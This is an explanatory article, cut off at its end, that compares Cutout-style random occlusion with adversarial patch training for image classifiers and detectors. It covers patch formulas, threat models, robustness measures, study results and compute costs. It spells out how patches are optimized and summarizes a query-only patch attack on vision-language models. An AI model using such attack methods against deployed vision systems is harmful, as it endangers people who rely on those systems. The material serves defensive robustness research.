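# Random occlusion and Cutout augmentation compared with adversarial patch training

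## What is an adversarial patch, and what are the two ways of training against it?

An adversarial patch is a small, visible region of an image whose pixel values an attacker has optimized to make a computer vision model fail. The model may be an image classifier, which gives one label to a whole picture, or an object detector, which draws boxes around objects and labels them. Patches are a kind of adversarial example, an input that an attacker alters to cause an error. Most early adversarial examples changed every pixel of an image by an amount too small for people to notice. A patch changes only one part of the image, but the attacker can change that part as much as they like. Patches are easy to use in the physical world because anyone with a colour printer can make one and put it on a table, a road sign or a T-shirt.

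In a well-known demonstration from *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues photographed a banana on a table, and VGG16, a standard classifier, labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. They then put a printed sticker on the table near the banana, leaving the banana in full view, and VGG16 labelled the new photograph "toaster" with 99% confidence.

The team made the sticker by adjusting its pixels step by step to raise the probability of "toaster", averaged over many photographs and over random positions, sizes and rotations of the patch. Because of this averaging, the attacker does not need to know the scene in advance. One person can compute the patch and others can print it. An ordinary picture of a toaster, pasted in as a control, fooled the classifiers far less often, so resemblance to a toaster cannot fully explain the patch's effect. Brown and colleagues believed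 that a classifier trained to give one label per image learns to detect the most salient item, and that optimization can produce something more salient than any real object, but they did not test this directly.

Object detectors are vulnerable too. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hiding attacks, in which a patch on a person or car makes the detector miss it, from appearing attacks, in which the detector mistakes the patch itself for an object. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists physical attacks that include stickers for road signs and vehicles and a series of adversarial clothing attacks. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a single patch, placed in a robot's field of view, that steers the robot towards an action the attacker chooses.

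### The patched image

The same short formula describes nearly all of these attacks. In the notation of Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, the patched image is

(1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

Here x is the original image, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. The mask m is a grid of the same size, with 1s where the patch lies and 0s elsewhere. The content δ holds the patch's pixel values, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term keeps the original image outside the patch and sets the pixels inside it to 0, and the second term fills those pixels with δ. An attacker can control the patch's location through m and its appearance through δ.

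Rao and colleagues mostly used 8 × 8 pixel patches on 32 × 32 pixel images. Such a patch covers 6.25% of the image and, with three colour channels, lets the attacker set 192 numbers freely.

Blank squares and random noise also fit the formula. If δ is a constant grey, the result is an image with a grey square on it. Random occlusion and adversarial patches are the same operation on the image and differ only in the method of choosing m and δ.

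### Two training objectives

Write f for the network, w for its weights, y for the correct label and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. Adversarial patch training then tries to solve this problem:

> minimize over w: the average over (x, y) of the *maximum* over (m, δ) of L(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ; w), y)

Random occlusion, the family of augmentations that includes Cutout (which blanks out a random square of each training image), tries to solve this one:

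> minimize over w: the average over (x, y) of the *average* over (m, δ), drawn from a fixed distribution, of L(f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ; w), y)

Adversarial patch training and random occlusion both cover part of the image and keep the correct label, so the network learns to give the right answer despite the covering. Adversarial patch training uses the covering that most harms the current network, while random occlusion draws one from a distribution that is fixed before training and doesn't depend on the network.

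Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so in practice training uses the worst δ and m that a search can find. Each step of the search needs a forward pass, which runs the network on the image, and a backward pass, which computes gradients back through it. Counting these passes is the natural way to measure training compute. Random occlusion adds almost no computation because it needs no search. A single random draw per image gives an unbiased estimate of the inner average, but it would give a very poor estimate of a maximum.

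Rao and colleagues leave half of each training batch unpatched, so that the network also trains on ordinary images. They also keep the patch out of the central 10 × 10 pixels, because a patch covering the object would make the label meaningless. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, let the rectangle appear anywhere in the image. They do not design it to produce a particular wrong label, reasoning that a defender cannot know which error an attacker wants.

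A network with a small average loss can still have a large worst-case loss, though a small worst-case loss does guarantee a small average, because an average never exceeds the maximum. Suppose an image had only 10,000 possible coverings, of which 9,999 gave a loss of 0.1 and one gave a loss of 10. The average would be about 0.101, so training on random coverings would have little loss left to reduce, but an attacker could still choose the covering that gives a loss of 10.

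*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) gives the same two objectives for small perturbations of the whole image, and judges that the averaged version does not make classifiers robust enough. Patches are a different kind of perturbation, so that conclusion may not apply to them. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) offers a hint about patches, based on tests of 127 published classifiers. Under random patches, a classifier's accuracy was close to a linear function of its accuracy on untouched images. The relation was looser under optimized patches, so accuracy on untouched images is a weaker guide to accuracy under attack.

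Random patches take less compute to make than optimized ones and remain appealing, especially when data are scarce. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, train car detectors for aerial images on fewer than 1,000 labelled examples. They put patches of random pixels on the cars because they consider adversarial training unstable with so little data.

### What an attacker may know and choose

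How strong a defence looks depends on the assumed attacker. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the trained network, including its gradients, and optimizes the patch directly against it. Adversarial patch training simulates this kind of attack.

An attacker without access to the target network can optimize a patch on another network and transfer it to the target. Transferred patches are often only partly effective. Pintor and colleagues optimized ten patches, each covering about 5% of the image, against three networks at once. One of the three, ResNet18, fell from 69.7% accuracy to 28.9%, and the other two ended near 10%. GoogLeNet, which was not used in the optimization, also started at 69.7% but fell only to 46.9%. Two other ordinary networks not used in the optimization also stayed above 40%.

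Some attackers have no access to a network's weights or to a useful stand-in model, but can send the network images and read its answers. In *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026) attack models that answer questions about pictures using only this kind of access. They blank out one tile of the image at a time, note which tiles change the text of the answer most, and then adjust noise in those tiles by trial and error. Keeping the weights secret therefore makes an attack harder but does not prevent it.

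Patches also differ in how many images they must work on. An image-specific patch is made for a single image, while a universal patch, such as Brown's sticker, must work across many. Image-specific patches are the harder test for a defence, because an attacker who can tailor the patch to each image can also use a universal one. Rao and colleagues tested both kinds against an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes. Image-specific patches raised the network's error to 100%, and universal patches aimed at one target class raised it to 74.8%.

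More realistic attacks tend to be weaker. A sticker on a car roof has to work from many angles and in changing light, so it must be universal, and its maker may well not have the detector's weights. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the transferred patch as the most practical attack and the patch optimized against the defended model as the most demanding. A result against one kind of attacker is not evidence of equal protection against a stronger kind.

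### Why the trained model needs a new attack

The maximum in the first objective depends on the weights w, so the worst patch changes as training changes the weights. A patch saved from before training was the worst case for the old weights, so it is a transferred patch when used against the new network. If the new network resists it, the attacker only needs to run the optimization again against the new weights.

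*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) tested Local Gradient Smoothing, a defence that dampens parts of an image where pixel values change abruptly. The defended classifier was 78% accurate against 42 × 42 pixel patches optimized without accounting for the smoothing, but only 14% accurate when the optimization accounted for it. This defence processes the image and leaves the classifier's weights unchanged, but whether the patch optimization accounts for the defence matters equally when the defence works by training.

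Past results give little reason to trust untested defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences, even though the original evaluations had already tried adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a particular defence. Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive patch attacks on detectors still got past many of the defences in their benchmark, though a few held up fairly well.

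The new attack must also be thorough. Rao and colleagues attacked the same adversarially trained network with searches of different lengths, and measured an error of 16.4% with 10 steps per patch and 57.2% with 1,000 steps. An attack can only show that certain images are vulnerable, so the accuracy left after it is an upper limit on the network's true robustness.

### The measures

Suppose a network is tested on 1,000 images, the number Rao and colleagues used for their CIFAR-10 attacks, and mislabels 90 of them with no patch present. An attacker then tries the remaining 910 and finds a successful patch for 400. Suppose also that a mathematical procedure proves, for 300 of the 1,000 images, that the network's answer is correct and that no patch of a stated size can change it.

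| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 910 of 1,000 | 91% |
| Test error without a patch | 90 of 1,000 | 9% |
| Robust test error | 90 + 400 of 1,000 | 49% |
| Robust accuracy | 510 of 1,000 | 51% |
| Certified robust accuracy | 300 of 1,000 | 30% |

Robust test error includes the 90 images that the network got wrong even without a patch. It also reflects the worst case for each image, because Rao and colleagues made 33 attempts per image in their main tests and counted an error if any attempt succeeded. With 1,000 images, an error rate near 50% has a sampling error of roughly three percentage points either way, so small differences between two networks are weak evidence that one is more robust.

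Attack success rate is defined less consistently. In the example, it could mean 400 of 910, or 44%. Pintor and colleagues use it for the share of images that the patch makes the network assign to one chosen wrong class. That share can be near zero even when the network assigns many images to other wrong classes.

The certified figure, unlike the others, rests on a proof that covers every possible patch of the stated size, including patches from an attacker who knows the defence in full. In the example, the true share of images that withstand every such patch lies between the certified 30% and the measured 51%. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified robust accuracy against a square patch that covers 2% of the pixels and can be placed anywhere in the image.

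Detectors need a different score because they can either miss an object or report one that is not there. A detector gives each box a confidence, and a user who accepts boxes with lower confidence gets more of the real objects but also more false ones. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the share of reported boxes that are right, averaged over the whole range from finding none of the objects to finding all of them. A box usually counts as right if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. Hiding patches left the eleven undefended detectors that Zheng and colleagues tested with an average AP of 0.31 for people. This does not mean the detectors found 31% of the people, and an AP cannot be converted into a robust test error.

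## How do Cutout, random erasing and Patch Gaussian change a training image?

Every method of random occlusion uses the patching formula from the last section, (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ, with a mask m and content δ that do not depend on the network. The designer chooses how large the covered region is, where it goes, what fills it, and what label the altered image carries. Cutout, random erasing and Patch Gaussian make these choices differently. Their inventors wanted better accuracy on ordinary images or on images with everyday damage such as occlusion, blur and noise, and did not test the methods against adversarial patches.

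### Cutout

DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, gave the simplest recipe. Each time an image comes up in training, Cutout does the following:

1. Shift and rescale the colour channels so that each has a mean of zero over the dataset.
2. Pick one pixel at random, anywhere in the image.
3. Centre a square of fixed size on that pixel and set everything under it to zero.
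4. Train on the result with the original label.

After the rescaling in step 1, zero is the dataset's average colour, so the square looks like a flat, dull tile.

DeVries and Taylor found that the size of the masked region mattered more than its shape. They chose the size of the square by testing several on a held-out tenth of the training images, and settled on 16 × 16 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 8 × 8 for CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but 100 classes. They suggest that telling many similar classes apart depends on small details, which would explain why CIFAR-100 needed a smaller square. Accuracy rose with the size of the square up to a peak and then fell, eventually below that of a network trained without Cutout.

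Only the centre of the square has to lie inside the image, so part of the square can hang over the edge. With a 16 × 16 square on a 32 × 32 image, only about 28% of squares fit entirely inside. The average square covers 19% of the image instead of the nominal 25%, and one centred on a corner pixel can cover as little as 6%. DeVries and Taylor found this overhang critical to good accuracy. They attribute this to the network also needing to train on some mostly intact images. Keeping the square inside the image but applying it only half the time worked about as well.

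Cutout costs almost nothing, because the computer's main processor can blank out the squares while the graphics processor trains the network.

The first version of Cutout used the network's activations to choose which regions to cover. For each image, DeVries and Taylor stored the network's most strongly activated feature map, enlarged it to the size of the image, and in the next pass through the data covered the regions where the map was above its mean. This often hid heads, legs or wheels. They dropped this targeted version because random squares gave equally good accuracy with less work. They compared the two only on ordinary test images, and the targeted version did not optimize the content of the covered region, so the comparison is little evidence on whether a defender can do without optimized patches.

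### Random erasing

Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2017), in *Random Erasing Data Augmentation*, made the size and shape of the region random as well. For image classification their settings were:

1. With probability 0.5, leave the image unchanged.
2. Otherwise, draw the share of the image to erase, between 2% and 40%, and the ratio of height to width, between 0.3 and 3.33.
3. For an erased area of S pixels and a ratio r, make the rectangle √(S × r) pixels high and √(S / r) pixels wide.
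4. Draw a random position for the rectangle's corner. If the rectangle would cross the edge of the image, go back to step 2.
5. Give every pixel in the rectangle a random value from 0 to 255, and keep the label.

On a 32 × 32 image, a share of 20% and a ratio of 0.5 give a rectangle about 10 pixels high and 20 wide. Large rectangles fail the test in step 4 more often than small ones, so those that pass tend to be smaller than the range in step 2 suggests.

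Zhong and colleagues also compared four ways of filling the rectangle, using an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. All four reduced the error on ordinary test images, from 5.17% without erasing to 4.31% with random values, 4.35% with the average colour of ImageNet, 4.62% with black and 4.85% with white.

The erased pixels need to form a block. When Zhong and colleagues scattered a similar number of random pixels over the whole image, the error rose to 6.52%.

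"Random Erasing Data Augmentation" also tests the method on object detectors, whose training data include a box around every object. It erases rectangles anywhere in the image, inside each object's box, or both, and lowers the maximum share of the image or box that a rectangle can cover to 20%. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of ordinary photographs with 20 kinds of object, these three options raised the mean AP of the detector Fast R-CNN from 0.691 to 0.705, 0.710 and 0.715 respectively.

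### Patch Gaussian

Patch Gaussian adds noise to a square region and leaves the original pixels underneath. The "patch" in its name is this noisy region, which nobody has optimized. Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, give these steps:

1. Draw a noise level σ uniformly between 0 and a maximum.
2. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of a copy of the image, on a scale from 0 to 1.
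3. Clip the results, so that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1.
4. Choose a random centre inside the image, as in Cutout, and copy the noisy pixels into a square of width W around it.
5. Keep the label.

In the notation of the patching formula, the new image is

(1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ clip(x + σε)

where ε holds an independent draw from the standard normal distribution for each pixel value. The content of the square depends on x, so some of the original picture can still show through.

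Large values of W or σ make Patch Gaussian behave like older methods. If W is large enough for the square to cover the whole image, m is 1 everywhere and the formula becomes clip(x + σε), which is ordinary Gaussian noise over the whole image. If W stays fixed and σ grows, the noise swamps the original values, and clipping sends nearly every value in the square to 0 or 1 with about equal probability, whatever the original value. The result is similar to Cutout because the square then holds no information about the image, but Cutout leaves a flat colour and Patch Gaussian leaves bright speckle.

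Lopes and colleagues' settings for CIFAR-10 lie between these extremes. With W = 25 pixels, the visible part of the square covers about 40% of the image on average. The maximum σ was 1.0, the full range of a pixel value. At that level, a mid-grey value becomes 0 or 1 about 62% of the time, while at σ = 0.1 the region is only grainy. The same selection procedure gave a maximum σ of 0.1 for noise over the whole image. Patch Gaussian can use much stronger noise, probably because the rest of the image usually stays clean.

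### Grids and borrowed pixels

Some methods related to Cutout spread the covered area over several squares. *Hide-and-Seek* (Singh, Yu and colleagues, 2018) divides the image into a grid and hides each cell with a fixed probability, for example 0.5 for a grid of 16 cells. It fills the hidden cells with the dataset's mean colour, μ, so that the first layer's average response stays the same when the hiding stops at test time. A filter in that layer computes a weighted sum of pixel values, Σ wᵢ · xᵢ, which averages about Σ wᵢ · μ over ordinary images, and a hidden cell filled with μ gives exactly this value. The same reasoning applies to Cutout. Black and white fills shift the average response. Uniform random values and ImageNet images both average close to mid-grey, which may be why random and mean fills performed similarly for Zhong and colleagues.

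In *GridMask Data Augmentation*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) delete a regular grid of squares from the image. A single large square can hide the whole object or miss it entirely, and evenly spaced squares make both outcomes less likely. Four numbers define the grid: the length of the repeating unit, its horizontal and vertical offsets, and a ratio r. The share of the image kept is 2r − r², which is 64% at r = 0.4, the setting for CIFAR-10.

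Other methods fill the hole with a piece of another training image. CutMix, from Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, combines images A and B with labels y_A and y_B:

> new image = M ⊙ x_A + (1 − M) ⊙ x_B
>
> new label = λ y_A + (1 − λ) y_B

Here M is 1 where image A remains, which is the reverse of m in the patching formula. The number λ, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, is the share of the image that comes from A. A dog picture with 40% of its area replaced by part of a cat picture gets the label "60% dog, 40% cat". On CIFAR-100, Yun and colleagues measured an error of 14.47% with the mixed label and 15.89% when they gave the image only the label of the larger part.

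*Patch augmentation* (Bloice, Roth and Holzinger, 2019) closely resembles CutMix. It cuts a rectangle of random size from one training photograph, pastes it at a random place in another, and mixes the labels by area.

| Method | Size of covered region | Position | Content | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | One square, fixed size | Random centre, may overhang | Mean colour | Kept |
| Random erasing | One rectangle, 2–40% of the image | Random, fully inside | Random values | Kept |
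| Patch Gaussian | One square, fixed or random size | Random centre, may overhang | Original pixels plus noise | Kept |
| Hide-and-Seek | Many grid cells | Each cell hidden at random | Mean colour | Kept |
| GridMask | Many squares, regularly spaced | Random offset | Mean colour | Kept |
| CutMix | One rectangle, any share of the image | Random | Part of another image | Mixed by area |
| Pasted-patch augmentation | One rectangle, random or fixed size | Random, fully inside | Part of another image | Mixed by area |

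The last column matters for patch robustness because a defender wants the network to ignore whatever is in the covered region. The first five methods train for this by keeping the correct answer the same. CutMix and pasted-patch augmentation train the network to predict the inserted content in proportion to its area. That proportion is small for a small patch, so these methods may still help, but their training target differs from that of adversarial patch training.

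Keeping the label is risky because a random square can hide the object that the label names. *IPF-RDA* (2025) raises this objection to Cutout and random erasing. A designer who knows where the important content is can use that knowledge to place the squares. *CA-Cut* (2025), a method for robots that navigate between crop rows under the plants' leaves, places them near the rows, the informative region in that task. In one setting, this reduced the average prediction error by 20.8% compared with ordinary Cutout.

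### Accuracy on ordinary and occluded images

DeVries and Taylor developed Cutout mainly to address natural occlusion, but they measured its benefit on ordinary test images. On CIFAR-10, Cutout reduced the error of a Wide ResNet, a common type of image classifier, from 3.87% to 3.08%. On STL-10, a set of larger photographs with only 5,000 labelled training images, the error fell from 14.21% to 12.74%.

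Cutout's effect on ImageNet accuracy depends on the training set-up. Yun and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard network, for 300 passes through the data, and Cutout with 112 × 112 squares raised its accuracy from 76.3% to 77.1%. Lopes and colleagues trained the same kind of network for 90 passes, and its accuracy was 76.4% without Cutout and 76.2% with 60 × 60 squares. Yun and colleagues had noticed that methods like Cutout need longer training, which may explain the difference.

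The gains also do not extend to every kind of image. In *AGVBench* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for identifying people by the veins in their hands, Cutout lowered the accuracy of all five networks tested on one palm-vein dataset, with the largest drop from 59.7% to 52.8%. Li and colleagues warn that augmentations designed for natural photographs can destroy the fine vein patterns used to tell people apart.

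Zhong and colleagues tested occlusion directly by covering parts of the CIFAR-10 test images with rectangles of random pixels. With half of each image covered, the error was 75.04% for the ordinary network and 56.36% for the one trained with random erasing. The improvement is large, but the conditions were favourable because the test rectangles had the same kind of content and range of shapes as those used in training.

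Cutout can help less when the squares in the test images are filled differently from those used in training. King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026), in *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, trained small ResNets on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and tested them on images with squares in each image's own dominant colour. Accuracy was 61.6% without Cutout, 62.3% after training with black squares and 65.7% after training with squares in matching colours. Each figure has a margin of error of about one percentage point, so the first two are too close to separate, and training with black squares helped very little on squares that differed only in colour.

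Yun and colleagues found better transfer in the other direction. Networks trained with CutMix, which leaves no blank holes, performed almost as well as networks trained with Cutout on images with a blank hole in the centre. One possible reason is that CutMix covers images with highly varied content, while standard Cutout always uses the same colour.

The texture of an occluder also affects accuracy. In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) studied a classifier for car models and distinguished two effects of occlusion: it hides part of the object, and it adds patterns that can mislead the network. Vegetation and rubble lowered accuracy more than plain grey regions did. In maps of which pixels influenced the network, the influence often shifted from the car to a textured occluder but stayed fairly stable under a grey one. Training with blank squares mainly gives a network practice with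 missing information.

Even these tests mostly use computer-drawn occluders. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) criticized this reliance in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion in Visual Recognition* and built a collection of 88,000 images that includes real occlusions taken from video. A network's score on synthetic squares therefore may not reliably predict even how well it handles a fence or a branch.

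### Patch Gaussian and common corruptions

Lopes and colleagues designed Patch Gaussian to improve both accuracy on clean images and robustness to noise, which was not the aim of Cutout or random erasing. They had noticed that Cutout improved only clean accuracy, while adding noise to the whole image improved only robustness.

They tested it on the Common Corruptions benchmark, which applies 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur and weather effects, at five levels of severity. The relative corruption error in the table below is a network's error on these images relative to the baseline's, so the baseline scores 1 and lower is better. The baseline used only flips and crops. The network is a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10.

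| Training | Clean accuracy | Relative corruption error | Same, without the noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 96.2% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cutout, 12 × 12 | 96.8% | 1.265 | 1.185 |
| Cutout, 16 × 16 | 97.0% | 1.002 | 0.953 |
| Noise over the whole image | 94.1% | 0.887 | 0.995 |
| Patch Gaussian | 96.6% | 0.797 | 0.858 |

Patch Gaussian reduced corruption error by about 20% and slightly raised clean accuracy. It also helped with corruptions other than the noise the network saw in training.

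Cutout raised the corruption error to 1.265 with the 12 × 12 square that the selection procedure picked, but left it unchanged with the 16 × 16 square that DeVries and Taylor recommend. On a second, larger network, Cutout reduced the error to 0.946 with a 7 × 7 square and to 0.912 with a 16 × 16 square, while Patch Gaussian reduced it to 0.713. These results suggest that Cutout has a small or inconsistent effect on corruption error and that Patch Gaussian clearly reduces it.

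The results on ImageNet were similar, but clean accuracy improved less. For ResNet-50, Patch Gaussian lowered the relative corruption error to 0.872, while clean accuracy fell from 76.4% to 76.0%. On the COCO dataset of everyday scenes, it also raised the mean AP of RetinaNet, an object detector, from 0.332 to 0.342 on clean images and from 0.116 to 0.261 on images with added Gaussian noise.

To find out why, Lopes and colleagues looked at spatial frequencies. Low frequencies are gradual changes across an image, such as a darkening sky, and high frequencies are fine detail and sharp edges. They added wave-like noise of one frequency and orientation at a time, then measured how much the first layer's output changed and how often the network made mistakes.

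Networks trained with noise over the whole image filter out high frequencies early. This makes them less sensitive to fine-grained noise but also removes useful detail, which may explain their lower accuracy on clean images. Networks trained with Cutout tended to use high frequencies, and their predictions remained sensitive to high-frequency noise. Networks trained with Patch Gaussian also let fine detail through the first layer, but high-frequency noise affected their predictions less. To make these differences easier to see, Lopes and colleagues trained the Cutout networks with larger squares and the whole-image networks with stronger noise, so the comparison illustrates a tendency more than it explains the exact scores in the table.

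None of these experiments used an adversarial patch. Lopes and colleagues say that they chose common corruptions over worst-case perturbations. Fog, blur and wave-like noise are not optimized against the network, so resisting them does not show that a network can resist a pattern optimized against it.

### Tests with small adversarial perturbations

Yun and colleagues and Bloice and colleagues did attack their networks, but with changes to the whole image. Both used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the image and moves every pixel value one small step in the direction that raises the loss:

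> attacked image = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ L)

The number ε, which is unrelated to the noise ε in Patch Gaussian, limits how far each value can move.

Bloice and colleagues trained two small ResNets on CIFAR-10, one of them with patches pasted over 25% of each image, and then attacked both. At ε = 0.001, the augmented network was 72.5% accurate and the ordinary one 64.3%. At ε = 0.03, they were 20.1% and 13.8% accurate. The augmented network was already more accurate on clean images, at 86.8% against 80.9%, so much of its lead existed before the attack. This lead of about six points grew to about eight at the smaller ε.

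In the ImageNet test by Yun and colleagues, Cutout's blank squares raised accuracy after FGSM only from 8.2% to 11.5%, while CutMix, which mixes labels, raised it to 31.0%. However, Li and colleagues found that methods of mixing images often left vein-recognition networks vulnerable to adversarial perturbations despite high clean accuracy, so the benefit of mixing is not general.

FGSM is also a weak attack because it takes only one step. Patch attacks usually take many steps, and Rao and colleagues found far more errors with longer searches than with short ones.

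FGSM and a patch change an image in different ways. On a 32 × 32 colour image, FGSM with ε = 0.03 can alter all 3,072 pixel values, but none by more than 3% of the full range. An 8 × 8 patch can set 192 of those values to anything in the range. A network may resist many tiny changes and still fail when a few pixels change completely, so accuracy under FGSM does not measure robustness to patches.

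## How does adversarial patch training work, and how much more does it cost?

Adversarial patch training adds an attack to every step of ordinary training. The attack keeps the network's weights fixed and searches for a patch that raises the loss on the current images. The network then trains on the patched images with their correct labels.

### The patch optimization loop

In the notation of the patching formula, Rao and colleagues run this loop for each image they attack:

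1. Fill the patch δ with random values between 0 and 1, and place it at a random position outside the centre of the image.
2. Paste the patch onto the image and run the network forward to get the loss L.
3. Run the network backward to get the gradient of L with respect to each pixel value in the patch.
4. Move every one of those values by a small fixed step ε in the direction that raises the loss: δ ← δ + ε × sign(∇L).
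5. Clip the results to between 0 and 1.
6. If the position is also to be optimized, try the patch two pixels away in one or more directions, and make the move that raises the loss most. If no move raises it, leave the patch where it is.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6, for 25 rounds in all, and keep the version of the patch that gave the highest loss.

Step 4 repeats the fast gradient sign method from the last section, changing only the pixels in the patch. The number ε limits the change in each step but not the total change. For a pixel to go from black to white in K steps, ε must be at least 1/K. For this reason, Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, set ε to 0.2 for one five-step method. Smaller steps can shape a finer pattern, but they need more passes through the network.

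Step 6 has to work by trial and error because the mask m moves in whole pixels and so has no gradient. Each candidate position requires a forward pass. Rao and colleagues tried one random direction per round in one version and all four directions in another. They compare each candidate's loss with the loss from step 2, which saves a forward pass. But that loss was computed before the pixel update in step 4, so part of the apparent gain from a move can come from the improved pixels.

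The loop improves the patch in small steps, so the result can depend on the random start. Rao and colleagues make one attempt per image in training and 33 in their main tests.

### The rectangular occlusion attack

The rectangular occlusion attack by Wu and colleagues slides a plain grey rectangle over the image, runs the network at each position, and picks the position with the highest loss. It then optimizes the rectangle's pixels at that position with 30 to 50 rounds of gradient steps and clipping. Wu and colleagues call training on the resulting images Defense against Occlusion Attacks (DOA).

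Trying every position is slow. A rectangle of 100 × 50 pixels fits into a 224 × 224 image in 125 × 175 = 21,875 ways, and each needs a forward pass. Wu and colleagues therefore offer a shortcut based on gradients. One forward and one backward pass on the unpatched image give the gradient gᵢ of the loss for every pixel value. If each value changes by a small amount dᵢ, the loss changes by about

> Σ gᵢ × dᵢ

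so an attacker can do more with a rectangle that contains large gradients. The shortcut adds up the squared gradients inside each possible rectangle, keeps the 30 or 10 positions with the largest sums, and tries the grey rectangle only there. The formula is accurate only for small changes, and a grey rectangle can change pixels a lot, so the forward passes on the shortlist are still worth their cost.

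The grey rectangle is similar to Cutout's blank square, but it is placed where it does the most damage. It measures how much the network's performance drops when a region is hidden, which is an imperfect guide to where an optimized pattern would do the most harm. Covering a piece of empty background may have little effect, for example, yet a misleading pattern could still work well there. Rao and colleagues' loop chooses moves using the patch's actual content, but it follows only local improvements.

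### DOA on faces and stop signs

Wu and colleagues tested DOA against patterned eyeglass frames that fool face recognition, stickers that fool a stop-sign classifier, and adversarial patches. The frames and scattered stickers are not single rectangles, so the first two tests also show whether the training carries over to shapes the network was not trained on.

The main comparisons are with two defences against small changes to the whole image. Lp adversarial training optimizes such changes during training and keeps them below a fixed size. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Both did little against the physical attacks, but DOA made the classifiers highly robust to them. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a later evaluation that shares two authors with the DOA paper, puts DOA's improvement against eyeglass frames at 80%, presumably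 meaning percentage points.

On face images, DOA was much less accurate against larger patches. Accuracy ranged from 57% to 92% across the variants of DOA when the patch covered 20% of the image, but only from 24% to 44% when it covered 25%. Some of that drop may be because the larger patch hides more of the face.

Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include a network trained on random or blank rectangles. The results are good evidence that a defender facing patches should train on patches rather than on faint changes to the whole image. They do not show how much of DOA's benefit comes from optimizing the rectangle's content, and how much a randomly filled rectangle would have given with almost no extra computation.

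Tong and colleagues also found that DOA protected one face recognition network, VGGFace, against eyeglass frames and against stickers on the cheeks and forehead, which cover about 20% of the image. It did not protect the network against face masks printed with an optimized grid of colours, which succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five systems tested. The grid is coarse because cloth cannot hold fine printed detail, so the attacker has fewer values to choose than with a pixel-level sticker. The mask probably makes up for this by covering the mouth, the chin and much of the nose.

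### Counting the passes

The extra cost comes almost entirely from the search. The following calculation uses Rao and colleagues' settings, but it is not theirs. A batch has 100 images, and the attack works on half of them for 25 steps each. The attack therefore needs 50 × 25 = 1,250 forward-backward passes, on top of the 100 that ordinary training needs. The total is 1,350, or 13.5 times the ordinary cost. In general,

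> cost relative to ordinary training = 1 + a × K

where a is the share of images under attack and K is the number of steps.

Testing candidate patch positions adds forward passes but no backward passes. Testing one position per step adds 1,250 forward passes, and testing four adds 5,000. The last column of the table converts everything to one unit by assuming that a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, a common rule of thumb.

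| Training on a batch of 100 | Extra forward-backward passes | Extra forward passes | Cost relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random occlusion | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Patch training, no moves | 1,250 | 0 | 13.5 |
| Patch training, one move tested per step | 1,250 | 1,250 | about 18 |
| Patch training, four moves tested per step | 1,250 | 5,000 | about 30 |

DOA can take even more computation per attacked image. With the gradient shortcut, 30 candidate positions and 50 steps, each image needs 51 forward-backward passes and 30 forward passes before the network trains on it. Searching for the position may not be worth the extra computation, since Rao and colleagues got better results on CIFAR-10, at an equal budget, by taking more pixel steps without moving the patch.

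The measured increase in training time can be smaller than these counts. Metzen and colleagues trained small ResNets on Tiny ImageNet on one GPU. Ordinary training took about 11 hours, and adversarial training with five steps on every image took about 47 hours. That is 4.3 times as long, compared with 6 times by the formula.

One likely reason is that the search needs gradients for the patch but not for the weights, so its backward passes can skip roughly half of the computation. By the same rule of thumb, a search pass then takes two-thirds as much compute as a training pass, and five steps give a multiple of 1 + 5 × ⅔, or about 4.3. The same saving would lower the 13.5 in the table to about 9. At 25 steps the multiple is on the order of ten, but the exact figure depends on the software and hardware.

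Patch training's main drawback is the extra compute it needs, since it does little harm to clean accuracy. Rao and colleagues found no loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they optimized random positions. Metzen and colleagues' method raised accuracy on clean Tiny ImageNet images from 55% to 59%.

### Reusing patches

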